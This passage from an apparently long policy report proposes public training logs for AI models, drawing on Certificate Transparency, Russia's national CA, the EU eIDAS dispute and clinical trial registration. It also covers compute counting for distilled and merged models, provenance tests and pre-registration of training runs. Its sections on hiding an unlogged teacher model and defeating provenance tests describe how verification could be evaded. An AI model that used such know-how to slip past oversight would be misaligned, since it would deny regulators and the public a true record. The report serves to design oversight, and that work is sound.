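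Kwon and Casper consider several penalties, including a ban on releasing models until the developer complies with its internal duties. Hubs and hosts could similarly refuse all of a company's models while any of its internal models remained unlogged. The company would then risk the revenue from all its products, which would cost most large developers much more than losing one release. A company with no products to sell would not have this reason to comply.

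Like Google's penalties for unlogged certificates, this penalty depends on someone finding out, and Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. An engineer who kept the chips running during an unlogged run would know about it, but California's protection might not cover their job.

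## Foreign hosting and rival logs

A few browser makers could set one logging rule for most of the world because websites and browsers both work across borders. An online shop in Brazil shows the same certificate to every visitor, and nearly all of them use Chrome, Safari, Edge or Firefox. A CA in any country must therefore satisfy those browsers to sell certificates to public websites. Governments had no part in setting the rule. The browser makers also had little to disagree about, since Mozilla adopted Google's list of logs and a nearly identical rule on receipts.

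Russia and the European Union have both challenged this arrangement. Russia created its own CA, which a popular Russian browser accepts. The EU passed a law that limits the conditions browsers may attach to certificates from state-approved CAs.

### Russia's national CA

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, foreign CAs such as DigiCert and Sectigo largely stopped working for Russian websites, according to the digital rights group EFF, and Russian banks lost their certificates. The Russian government responded by creating a national CA under its digital ministry. *The Threat of State-Level Surveillance Using HTTPS Interception* (Dirksen, 2025) reports that Yandex Browser supports this CA but Chrome, Firefox and Safari do not. Yandex Browser had over 22 per cent of the Russian market and less than 1 per cent worldwide. Atom is the only other browser with the CA's root certificate built in,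 according to 360.ru's *Браузеры перестали открывать сайты российских банков*.

For four years hardly any websites used the national CA. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) found the national CA's certificates on 17 of about 165,000 .ru sites on 15 June 2026. Let's Encrypt had about 74 per cent, and GlobalSign, a Japanese-owned CA registered in Belgium, had 13.4 per cent.

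GlobalSign had started revoking the certificates of sanctioned Russian companies two days earlier. Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) describes how large banks moved to HARICA, a Greek academic CA, and then to China's TrustAsia. By 3 August, seven of them were using the national CA on at least some of their sites. By November, foreign CAs had revoked about 11,000 certificates belonging to 1,300 Russian organisations, and GlobalSign was planning another wave, according to CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026).

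CNews blames rules from the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and CAs agree on standards. OpenNET's *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у компаний, находящихся под санкциями* disputes this. The clauses on sanctions concern extended-validation certificates and have existed since at least 2022. OpenNET suggests that GlobalSign's lawyers or regulators had changed their reading of EU sanctions law. If so, browser makers did not start the revocations, although their refusal to trust the national CA made the consequences much worse for the banks.

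The ministry now asks people to install its root certificate by hand. *It's safe and it won't affect your device* (Meduza, 2026) reports that the ministry describes this as safe. But an installed root can certify any website, including Gmail, and the state also controls filtering equipment at Russian internet providers. When Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a similar certificate in 2019, Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it even on devices whose owners had installed it. 360.ru's installation instructions suggest that the companies have not blocked the Russian root.

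### One company's browser and log

Yandex has copied much of Certificate Transparency. According to Yandex's *National certification authority certificates*, its browser checks the national CA's older certificates against a public list of domains and requires those issued after 19 May 2022 to appear in a public log. Yandex's *Certificate Transparency policy* resembles Google's and, like it, requires each log operator to declare its independence.

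For now, Yandex's browser accepts a certificate with a receipt from Yandex's own log alone, though Yandex plans to require a second log as well. Yandex also decides which other logs count. Dirksen assumes that the Russian state has controlled the browser since Russian investors bought it in 2024. On that assumption, the state could order the CA to issue a false certificate and order Yandex to supply a receipt without publishing the entry. A second log would help only if its operator could refuse a similar order.

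Someone who installs the root in Chrome may have even less protection. Chrome treats a manually installed CA like a company's private one and, unlike Yandex Browser, does not require receipts, so a false Gmail certificate from the national CA would not have to appear in any log.

Apps can bypass the browsers' decision by including the root certificate in their own files. Tolley, Morse and Crandall examined 1,394 Android apps from the Russian store RuStore and found a certificate from the national CA in 399 of them (28.6 per cent) (*Beyond OS Trust Stores*, 2026). Among the 100 most downloaded apps, those with the certificate accounted for 81.4 per cent of downloads. The researchers inspected the files without running the apps, so some apps may never use the certificate.

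From March 2027, a law signed in June 2026 will let the government name Russian browser developers that must install the national CA's root certificate, according to SecurityLab's *Нужно ли устанавливать сертификат Минцифры* (2026). The government still has to issue the detailed rules. The law also creates a register of the CA's certificates, which CNews reports will be open to anyone. This register is weaker than a public log because the CA maintains it itself, just as DigiNotar kept its own records.

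### The eIDAS dispute

The EU's challenge came through eIDAS, its law on electronic identification, which it revised in 2024. A CA can become "qualified" under this law if it passes audits and accepts supervision by a member state. It may then issue qualified website certificates, which name the legal person behind a site.

Article 45 of the revised law requires browsers to recognise these certificates and display the identity data in a user-friendly way. It also bars mandatory requirements for the certificates beyond those in the law. Article 45a allows a browser maker to take precautionary measures against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach. The browser maker must notify the Commission and the national supervisor, among others. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to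 end the measures.

Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers campaigned against the draft in 2023. They feared that any member state could approve a CA and use it to intercept traffic throughout the EU, and that browsers could not remove the CA or require extra safeguards such as logging. DigiNotar was a strong precedent because it had issued qualified certificates under Dutch supervision before the attack.

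Supporters wanted people to see which company was behind a website, and Chrome had moved that information out of the address bar in 2019. They also objected that a few private companies, mostly American, could shut a European CA out of the market even if it met every legal requirement. An elected government at least answers to its citizens for the CAs it approves.

The final text is a compromise. Recital 65, in the law's introduction, preserves browsers' freedom to protect web traffic with the technology they consider most appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so the two sides could still disagree about whether a browser may refuse a qualified certificate for lack of receipts. A European technical standard can avoid the problem by having the site use two certificates. The browser checks an ordinary certificate for the connection under its own rules,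 and a separate qualified certificate shows who owns the site.

A similar law for AI could require hubs to accept any model with a state-approved training record. If it also barred hubs from adding conditions, they could not require a second log or stronger evidence, and the least demanding government would in effect set the standard for everyone.

### Weights from abroad

Even without such a law, an acceptance rule for AI would have less reach than the browsers' rule, because people can obtain a model from abroad without going through a domestic gatekeeper.

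| Situation | Who at home can refuse | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign host serves domestic users | app stores, users' devices, business customers | use through the host's website |
| A foreign hub offers downloads | cloud hosts, business customers, loading software | private copies on users' own machines |
| A foreign developer has no domestic users | nobody | everything |

A foreign host has the strongest reason to comply if it wants domestic customers. Business customers could make a record a condition of their contracts, and phones could block connections to servers without an acceptable attestation. App stores could remove the host's app. In a partial precedent, the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025 over a privacy dispute. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. A government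 could also order internet providers to block the site, but some users would get around this with a virtual private network.

The main download hub outside the United States is ModelScope, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face has been blocked in mainland China since 2023, so many Chinese developers publish their models on both hubs. If Hugging Face refused one of these models, users could often find the same files on ModelScope. vLLM, a popular program for loading models, can switch between the two hubs with a single setting.

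Blocking the foreign hub would not solve this either. China blocks Hugging Face, but people there can still download many of its models from a mirror site. Anyone with a copy of the files and somewhere to host them can set up a mirror.

Chinese open-weight models already have many users abroad. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face reported in late 2025 that models from Chinese developers made up about 17 per cent of recent open-model downloads, slightly more than those from American developers. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may serve millions of people from one copy. More directly, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models.

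American cloud companies also host Chinese models. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon both offered it within two weeks. Customers could use the model without sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China. Microsoft and Amazon could have required a training record before offering R1, but DeepSeek would have lost little direct revenue by refusing because it gave the weights away.

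A foreign developer with no domestic users loses nothing from these refusals. Its government might use the model for military research, or the company might keep it for its own work. Other governments would have to look for the hardware instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips through their supply chain, because covert data centres may be hard to find and developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites.

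### Why a downloaded copy cannot be recalled

A website has to show its certificate each time a browser makes a new secure connection, so browser makers can stop trusting a CA and the change can take effect within days. Even if they do nothing, a 90-day certificate soon expires. Running a downloaded model requires no further approval, so its owner can run it offline for years or give copies to other people.

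In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then soon withdrew them because they had missed a required toxicity test. Other people had already downloaded the files and put them back online. An acceptance rule requiring proof of the test could have stopped the first upload to the hub, but it could not have retrieved the copies.

Removal also has to be almost perfect to work. If people have downloaded 100,000 copies and 99 per cent of them delete theirs, 1,000 copies remain, and any one of them could be used to restart distribution. Scher and Thiergart say that keeping track of every copy of a deployed model is difficult, and they suggest preventing the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre. This is no longer possible once a developer publishes the weights.

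Refusal can still limit how widely people use the model. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A standard server with eight H100 chips has

8 × 80 = 640 gigabytes

of memory on those chips, so it cannot hold the full model. Users can compress the weights or buy more hardware, but most would find it easier to pay a host. If the large cloud companies refused the model, these users would have to accept a worse version, go to a smaller host or choose another model. A bank that refused unlogged models would similarly protect its own customers from a model of unknown origin, and a group of large buyers might persuade the developer to log its next one.

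A cloud company's refusal to host a model would do little against a determined attacker who needs only one copy. It would also matter less for small models, which fit on a laptop. Refusal could therefore reduce ordinary commercial use far more than deliberate misuse.

### What recognising a rival's log would take

Governments could reduce these gaps by recognising each other's logs, so that American and Chinese hubs would accept records from both countries' logs. Recognition between Russia and the West is currently one-way even for certificates. Yandex Browser follows Google's policy for foreign CAs, but Chrome rejects the Russian CA.

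The logs would first need common entry rules, because existing laws cover different models. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP exceeds the EU's threshold but falls below those in California, New York and Illinois. China requires a filing only if someone offers a qualifying public service. Governments would also have to agree on what evidence each entry needs. If one log required only a developer's signature and another required hardware attestation, developers with something to hide would choose the first.

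Even engineers who share a goal find it hard to agree on details. When Wilson published Mozilla's log policy in October 2025, operators asked whether a log had to accept every newly trusted CA or only those on the list when the log opened. One operator said that its two logs might accept different CAs, because the software behind one of them needed a disruptive restart to update its list. Chrome's representative later said that Chrome required logs to keep accepting newly trusted CAs. Mozilla settled on requiring updates within a "reasonable time", with some flexibility for operators that explained a delay.

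A log would also have to record models that its own government disliked. Google set a precedent in 2016 when it opened a log for CAs that browsers had stopped trusting or did not yet trust (Smith, 2016, *Certificate Transparency for Untrusted CAs*). Listing a certificate there did not mean endorsing it. Sanctions could make this neutrality hard to maintain. HARICA at first refused to revoke the Russian banks' certificates because they identified only a domain, but the Greek supervisor later appeared to confirm that they had been revoked. A log operator might face the same pressure over a sanctioned AI developer.

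Operators in several countries would reduce each government's power over the record. Suppose there are n independent logs and hubs require receipts from k of them. To hide an entry behind valid receipts, k operators must cooperate. To keep a developer out, enough operators must refuse its entry to leave fewer than k, which takes

n − k + 1

of them. With one American and one Chinese log, both required, hiding an entry takes two operators, but either can block the other country's models. Adding a third log in a neutral country and requiring any two receipts means that both hiding and blocking take two. The calculation fails if two of the governments usually act together, since their logs then count as one.

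Rivals would also have to read each other's logs. They could exchange signed roots to detect a split view and keep full copies in case an operator deleted entries. A rival state might be a better monitor than anyone at home because, unlike ordinary readers, it has both a motive to expose a false training record and the means to do so, including intelligence agencies and its own estimates of how many chips a developer owns. But it may also have a motive to make false accusations, so other countries would need evidence they could check for themselves.

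Baker and colleagues propose using devices vetted by both sides to intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Versions could be added to existing hardware, but nobody has yet shown that they would withstand a state determined to cheat. Re-running part of the training would need a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Until such equipment exists, two rival governments could confirm that they were reading the same entries, but not that the entries were true.

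## Whether a record covers every run behind a model

A CA issues a certificate in one act, by signing it, and a browser can trace the signature back to a trusted root. Model weights have no such chain of signatures, so a developer can build a model from the weights or outputs of several earlier models, and the new model will work equally well whether or not its record names them.

A gatekeeper that looked only at the final run could accept a model whose abilities came mostly from a run that nobody had logged. The record therefore has to list the ancestor runs and how each one contributed.

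### How one run feeds another

Some models start from an earlier model's weights. In continued training, a developer trains existing weights further on more general text. Fine-tuning works the same way but uses a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as medical questions and answers. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them number by number, and takes very little computation.

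Other models are connected to an earlier model only through its outputs. In distillation, the developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Synthetic data is any model-generated text used in training, whether or not the developer wants to imitate the model that generated it, so the two categories overlap. Developers also carry out experimental runs and discard the weights, and the released model benefits from those runs only through what the staff learned.

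A model can inherit both weights and training data from other models. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B, released in January 2025, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama weights on text produced with its own much larger R1 model. A record that listed only Llama would correctly identify the source of the original weights but omit the source of most of the new reasoning ability.

Compressed copies are the easiest case. If a user rounds a model's weights, the new file needs only a short entry that names the original and the rounding method. If the method always gives exactly the same result, anyone with the original can repeat the rounding and check that the hashes match.

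### A small student with a large teacher

Suppose Example Labs trains a teacher with 1 trillion parameters, uses it only internally and doesn't log it. The training takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which by the usual formula corresponds to about 33 trillion tokens. The teacher then writes 1 trillion tokens of training text. At about 2 operations per parameter per token, this costs

2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

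The company next trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including the teacher's trillion:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The student's record shows the sum of these two figures, 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the teacher's training also counted, the total would be about 2.03 × 10²⁶, which is 70 times as much and exceeds the thresholds in the EU and all three US states.

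Either total can be defended. The teacher may have many students, and counting its training toward each one would put a tiny spam filter trained on a few thousand of its answers in the same class as the teacher. But a good student can come close to its teacher on some tasks, and 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then be a poor guide to what it can do. A log could keep the student's figure unchanged and require a separate entry for the teacher, so readers would see both numbers and how the runs were connected.

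### The European Commission's counting rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover most of these relations in an annex on estimating compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. To find out whether a model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold, its provider adds up compute as follows.

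| Relation | What the provider counts | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training and fine-tuning | the earlier training and the new training | nothing |
| Merging | the training behind all the merged weights | nothing |
| Distillation | the student's training, and the generation of non-public training text | the teacher's training |
| Synthetic data | generation of non-public data, including rejected samples | generation of publicly accessible data |
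| Discarded experiments | nothing | runs that help only through the lessons people learn from them |

Providers can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Under these rules, Example Labs would report 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the student. If it made the teacher's trillion tokens public, the figure would fall to 9 × 10²³, even though the student would be the same. The European Commission leaves out public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data, which is a good reason when a developer finds the text on the web but a weak one when the company generated it.

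Example Labs may still have separate duties for the teacher, because the AI Act can cover an internal model if a commercial product depends on it. A teacher that generated a fifth of a commercial student's training text could meet that condition, and Example Labs would then have to notify the AI Office about the teacher.

Merging can push a model over the threshold with almost no new computation. If Example Labs averaged two 70-billion-parameter models that had each taken 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the result would count as 1.26 × 10²⁵. However, a simple sum is misleading if the two models share an ancestor. Suppose both are fine-tuned versions of one base model, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴, and each fine-tuning took 10²³. Adding their totals gives 1.28 × 10²⁵, but this counts the base twice. A log in which each run had its own entry could use

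cumulative compute = Σ C(r), over all distinct runs r in the model's ancestry,

where C(r) is the compute that the rules count for run r. This gives 6.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The guidelines do not settle which total applies.

They are also unclear about some discarded work. Suppose Example Labs trains five versions of its 70-billion-parameter model, using 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and releases the one with the best test scores. Discarding the other four looks much like discarding samples, which count toward the total, but the company could argue that those four runs only taught its staff something and report 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A training record could avoid this dispute by listing the compute for discarded runs separately.

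The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The main indication is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Example Labs' 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens of further training. A hobbyist who fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens uses 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of that. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

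Even a company that passes this mark has to document only its own changes and new data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These limits spare small developers much paperwork, but they can leave the record of a model's history fragmented. If three companies modified a model in turn and each used 30 per cent of the original compute, none would become a provider, although total compute would have almost doubled. A log would need a link for every modification, but the link could be as short as the original model's hash and the word "fine-tuned".

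### A rule that every named ancestor needs an entry

A hub could apply the rule automatically. When Example Labs uploads the student, the hub finds the teacher's hash in the ancestor field and looks it up in the log. If the teacher has no entry, the hub refuses the student. Otherwise, it repeats the check for the teacher's ancestors, back to runs that began with random weights.

Example Labs could still keep the teacher's weights secret, but it would have to publish their hash and the figure of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule would bring into the log some internal models that no gatekeeper handled. It would not affect an internal model with no released descendants.

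Suppose N is the set of ancestors that developers name for accepted models, P is the set of all actual ancestors, and L is again the log. The rule ensures that N ⊆ L, but readers want to know that P ⊆ L, which follows only if developers name every ancestor. The rule also gives developers a reason to leave ancestors out. If Example Labs names the student's teacher, it must reveal a model it wanted to keep quiet, but if it writes "none", the hub accepts the student. The rule does make the omission a false statement, and a regulator that discovered it could punish the company.

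### Older models and small developers

Many popular base models are older than any training log would be. Their developers may have deleted the checkpoints or gone out of business, so nobody could provide evidence about the training. If hubs refused every model derived from them, thousands of people who had fine-tuned these models would lose access because they could not supply the missing evidence.

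Google dealt with a similar problem in 2015 by shipping Chrome with a list of extended-validation certificates that were already in the logs. A training log could likewise start with the hashes of all the models then on the main hubs, marked as having no evidence about their training. The hubs could compile this list without work by the publishers. The list would have to close on a fixed date, because otherwise a developer could pass off a new model as an old one. Developers could add the hashes of unreleased models before that date without publishing the files.

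Google could drop its list of exempt certificates after two and a half years because certificates expire. Model weights don't expire, so the exemption for old models would have to be permanent, though it would probably matter less as developers moved to newer base models.

A small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model would have little to do, because software could copy the ancestor's hash into the new record. Text from a hosted model is harder to record because the company never receives the weights, so it can't calculate their hash, and it may not know when the host replaces them. The host would have to supply an entry number with the text. If it refused, the hub would turn away the small company's model, while the host would lose at most the customers who wanted to publish models of their own.

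Lawmakers could exempt minor ancestors, but they would need to choose the measure carefully. Suppose the rule covered only ancestors with at least 10 per cent of the compute in a record. The teacher's writing accounts for 69 per cent of the student's 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the teacher would be covered. If the teacher had written only 10 billion tokens, its share would be about 2 per cent and it would be exempt, even though a small set of well-chosen examples can change a model considerably.

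Exempting small ancestors would work better than exempting small contributions. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for each ancestor, Example Labs would have to log the teacher however little text it had generated, while most hobbyists' models would need no entry when others built on them. The hub would still have to check the ancestors of exempt models, because a small model can have a large teacher. The rule would also need an exception for chatbot text that developers collect from the web without knowing which model generated it.

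### Testing whether two models are related

Outsiders can sometimes discover an ancestor that a record omits. If both models are public and have the same design, outsiders can compare their weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the two sets of weights remain very similar, whereas the weights of models that started from different random numbers don't match position by position. This comparison doesn't work for a student and a teacher of different sizes.

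Other tests use only the models' outputs. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reran a test by Nikolic and colleagues (2025), which checks whether two models' outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. Among 176 language models, the test identified 146 of 160 true descendants (91 per cent) and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

These are good results, but a larger share of matches would be false on a large hub, where related pairs are rarer. One pair in 16 was related in this trial, and over 99 per cent of the matches were correct. If only one pair in 1,000 were related, the same error rates would make about 31 per cent of matches false. The trial also produced only one false match, which is too few to measure the error rate precisely. A hub could use the test to decide which developers to question, but it should not refuse a model on this evidence alone.

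A match doesn't show which model came first, and the two may only share an ancestor. *Witness Overlap* therefore adds a second stage that uses other models from the same family to work out the direction. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) handles models with several ancestors, such as merged models, by returning a set of likely relatives instead of a single best match. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, it achieved 96 per cent coverage, and the sets contained 2.1 models on average. The method can pick only from the candidates it is given, so it would miss an unlogged teacher that nobody had supplied.

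*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the ancestor model's training text. Developers shuffle this text at random, and later passages leave stronger traces in the finished model than earlier ones. If a suspect model's behaviour follows the same order, coincidence is an unlikely explanation, and the method puts a provable limit on false positives. It can also work from text the suspect model has written. Further training would probably weaken the traces, since newer examples reduce the effect of older ones. The test also requires the ancestor's training order, which an inspector could obtain if the ancestor's developer had committed to it in a logged record.

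All these tests are less reliable if a developer tries to defeat them. *Stemma* (2026), which also tests models through their outputs, assumes that the provider may know the general method but has not altered the model or its interface to avoid detection. This assumption is reasonable for someone who fine-tunes a model and forgets to credit it, but less so for a company hiding a model's ancestor from a regulator.

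### Why an unlogged teacher is hard to find

Distillation is harder to detect than fine-tuning because the student doesn't inherit any weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if someone made it by further training or compressing a base model, and contrasts this with independent training from scratch. Example Labs' student fits neither description, since it began with random weights but learned from a trillion tokens of the teacher's text. Error rates measured on fine-tuned models therefore may not apply to students.

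The palimpsest method could in principle detect distillation, because a student model's behaviour depends statistically on its teacher's training. But the surviving trace may be too weak to detect, and a limit on false positives does not rule that out. A very sensitive test might also link a new model to many others that its developer never deliberately used, because chatbots have written a lot of the text on the web.

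Most of these tests were also designed for a company that suspects a rival of copying its model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* notes that the owner of the base model is usually the one looking for copies, and normally has full access to that model. *Stemma* also requires access to the source model, because it uses that model's probabilities for each next token. But only Example Labs has access to its teacher, and it is hiding that model. Outsiders could compare the student with every public model and find no match, but they would get the same result if the teacher had never existed.

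Evidence from the training run has a similar limit. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a proof that a released model came from a named public one through declared fine-tuning. The proof, a file of about 4 to 6 megabytes, also ties the run to a list of data sources, licences and limits on how much the developer could take from each. It would stop a developer from naming the wrong starting model. However, if the developer described text from a teacher model as "licensed articles", the proof would show that the run used those files, but not who wrote them. Re-running part of the training would not show who wrote them either.

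To trace the text, an inspector would need evidence from the time the teacher generated it. The attestation system Atlas could connect the teacher's output to the student's training if both took place on attested machines. If Example Labs imported the trillion tokens as an ordinary file, Atlas could trace them back only to that file. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to verify that models and their outputs were generated as claimed, which would cover the teacher's text if Example Labs had declared the teacher.

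If it had not, the chips might still give the teacher away. At 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, the teacher's training would take

2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 5.8 million chip-days,

or about 58,000 chips for 100 days. The student's own run would need only 1,000 chips for 26 days. Inspectors under Baker and colleagues' scheme would be looking for runs as large as the teacher's and could miss the student's. They would still have to get access to the data centre's records or find someone who knew what the 58,000 chips had been doing.

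## Registering a run before it starts

A log that requires entries only at release misses every model its developer keeps private. The log could instead require an entry before training begins, when the developer may not yet know whether it will sell the model. Certificate Transparency already uses this order: CAs log a precertificate before they issue the certificate. Medical journals have applied a similar rule to clinical trials since 2005, so there are two decades of evidence on how well it works.

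### Opening and closing entries

Unlike a precertificate, an entry made before training can't describe the finished product in full. The weights don't exist yet, so their hash has to go into a second entry when the run ends. For Example Labs' 45-day run, the sequence might be as follows:

1. In late February the company submits an opening entry. It gives the planned dates, the chips, any ancestor runs and an upper limit on compute, say 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with hashes of the code and data.
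2. The log returns a receipt with an entry number.
3. On 2 March the run starts. The company derives the random starting weights from the log's latest signed root and the hash of its dataset.
4. On 16 April the run ends. The company submits a closing entry with the number of the opening entry, the outcome, the compute actually used (6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and the hash of the final weights.
5. If the company releases the model, the hub hashes the file, finds the closing entry and follows its link back. It refuses the model if there is no opening entry or if the run began first.

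The third step is there to prevent backdating. Nobody could have known the signed root before the log published it, so an inspector who re-ran the beginning of the run could confirm that it started after the root's publication. Without this step, the hub would have to trust the developer about when training began.

An opening entry is useful even if nothing follows it.

| Entries in the log | What a reader can infer |
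|---|---|
| opening entry, planned end date still ahead | the run is planned or under way |
| opening entry, planned end date long past | the run is late, failed or never started, or the model is finished and in internal use |
| closing entry marked "abandoned" | the developer claims there is no finished model |
| closing entry with a hash, no release | a finished model exists that no hub has handled |

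In the earlier example of ten large runs and six released models, the log would now have ten opening entries. A monitor could name the developers of the four runs without a released model, say roughly how large those runs were, and ask what happened to them.

The second row is ambiguous. A precertificate commits a CA to the certificate. A regulator could likewise treat an opening entry as a commitment, and assume that an overdue run had produced a model unless the developer showed otherwise. This would also discourage developers from hiding their real plans among dozens of entries for runs they never meant to start.

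All of this assumes that developers make the opening entry. A hub can require one only for models that somebody uploads, and it is unclear whether that rule would lead developers to register their unreleased models too.

### The journals' rule of 2005

Medical research had a similar problem. A company could run several trials of a drug and publish only those that made it look good, and doctors wouldn't know that the others existed. In its September 2004 statement *Clinical Trial Registration*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial only if it was in a public registry by the time it enrolled its first patient. The rule covered trials starting after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register.

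US law already required companies to register some trials of treatments for serious conditions, but many had not complied. *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* reports that, in a three-month check in mid-2004, the drug industry had registered only 66 per cent of the trials it was supposed to.

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) counted the entries in the main US registry before and after the journals' deadline.

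| Type of study and who registered it | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| trials, US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| trials, industry | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| trials, universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| observational studies | 2,128 | 3,359 |
| total | 13,153 | 22,714 |

Most of the increase came in the weeks around 13 September. Scandals over the drugs Paxil and Vioxx had also put pressure on companies, but the timing and the kind of trials companies added suggest that the journals caused the increase. About 45 per cent of the added trials fell outside the US legal duty to register, compared with 4 per cent of the industry trials registered before.

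Part of the rush was a backlog of older trials. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found a similar peak in Japan around September 2005, after which one registry received fewer than 40 trials a month for about two and a half years. But the US registry kept growing. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reported that it held more than 40,000 trials by April 2007, with over 200 new ones a week.

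Some early entries in clinical trial registries were nearly useless. In May 2005, 120 of the 132 entries from the drug company Merck gave no specific name for the drug. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in *Update on Trials Registration*, complained about phrases such as "investigational drug" and warned that journals would treat uninformative entries as inadequate. By October, only one of Merck's 184 entries lacked a specific drug name. A training log would need to be equally strict, or developers could enter descriptions as vague as "research run" and "various data".

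### Trials that were late or missing

To count the trials missing from a registry, researchers need a separate list of trials. Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025), in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, got one from research ethics committees, which have to approve a trial before it starts. They searched registries and journals for 347 trials that committees in Britain, Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved about eight and a half years earlier, in 2016. Sponsors had registered 84.7 per cent in advance and 9.5 per cent late. The team couldn't find the other 5.8 per cent in any registry, although some of those trials may never have enrolled a patient.

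Of the 347 trials, 98 had not been published in a journal, but 80 of those (82 per cent) were in a registry. Among the 249 published trials, 247 (99 per cent) were registered. The journals' rule therefore seems to have affected many trials that never appeared in a journal. But 18 of the 20 unregistered trials were also unpublished, so readers had no way of discovering them.

Journals may have rejected some of the unpublished trials. By 2016, some governments also required registration, so the 82 per cent is the combined result of their rules and the journals' rule. The journals' rule alone would probably have achieved less.

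The registry was still informative when a trial produced nothing else. Of the 80 registered but unpublished trials, 27 had results in a registry. The other 53 had no public results, but anyone could see that the trials had existed and whom to ask about them. *Nonpublication Rates and Characteristics of Registered Randomized Clinical Trials in Digital Health* used registry entries to identify trials and found that 150 of 556 had no publication reporting a main outcome.

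Late registration was common even among published trials, where editors could have refused the paper. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* (Gopal, Wallach and colleagues, 2018) found that 99 of 439 registered trials were at least 30 days late, with a median delay of eight months. In 67 of the 99, the researchers could have seen some results for the main outcome before registering. Only one of the 99 papers mentioned the delay. *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years* (Nelson, Tse and colleagues) found that 23 of 100 registered trials from papers indexed in 2024 were late, so enforcement doesn't seem to have improved much.

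It also varied between journals. In November 2010, according to *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications*, 38 of 39 trial reports in the ICMJE's own member journals gave a registration number, compared with 95 of 190 in other journals that said they followed its requirements. Harriman and Patel (2016), in *When are clinical trials registered?*, found that researchers had registered 33 of 108 trials published in the BMC journals in 2013 in advance. A researcher rejected by one journal could usually publish in another, much as a developer refused by one hub can upload its model to another.

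Editors are right to object to late entries, because someone who registers only after seeing the results can leave out the trials that went badly. ICMJE's current guidance, *L. Clinical Trials*, says registration at the time of submission meets none of the policy's purposes, which include preventing selective publication. A model hub that accepted late opening entries would have the same problem, since developers would wait to file them until they had decided to release the model.

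### Why researchers register trials they never publish

When a trial begins, the researchers don't know how it will turn out, and most hope to publish. If they don't register, they give up that option. A developer faces a similar choice at the start of a run. Let p be the chance that it will want to release the model, G what it would gain from release, and c the cost of registering in advance, including anything the entry gives away to rivals. It has a reason to register if

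p × G > c.

Suppose G is $1 billion and c is $100 million. A developer that sees a 20 per cent chance of releasing the model expects to gain $200 million by keeping the option to release it, so it registers the run. If it then keeps the model for itself, the opening entry remains in the log. At a 5 per cent chance, the expected gain is only $50 million, so the developer doesn't register.

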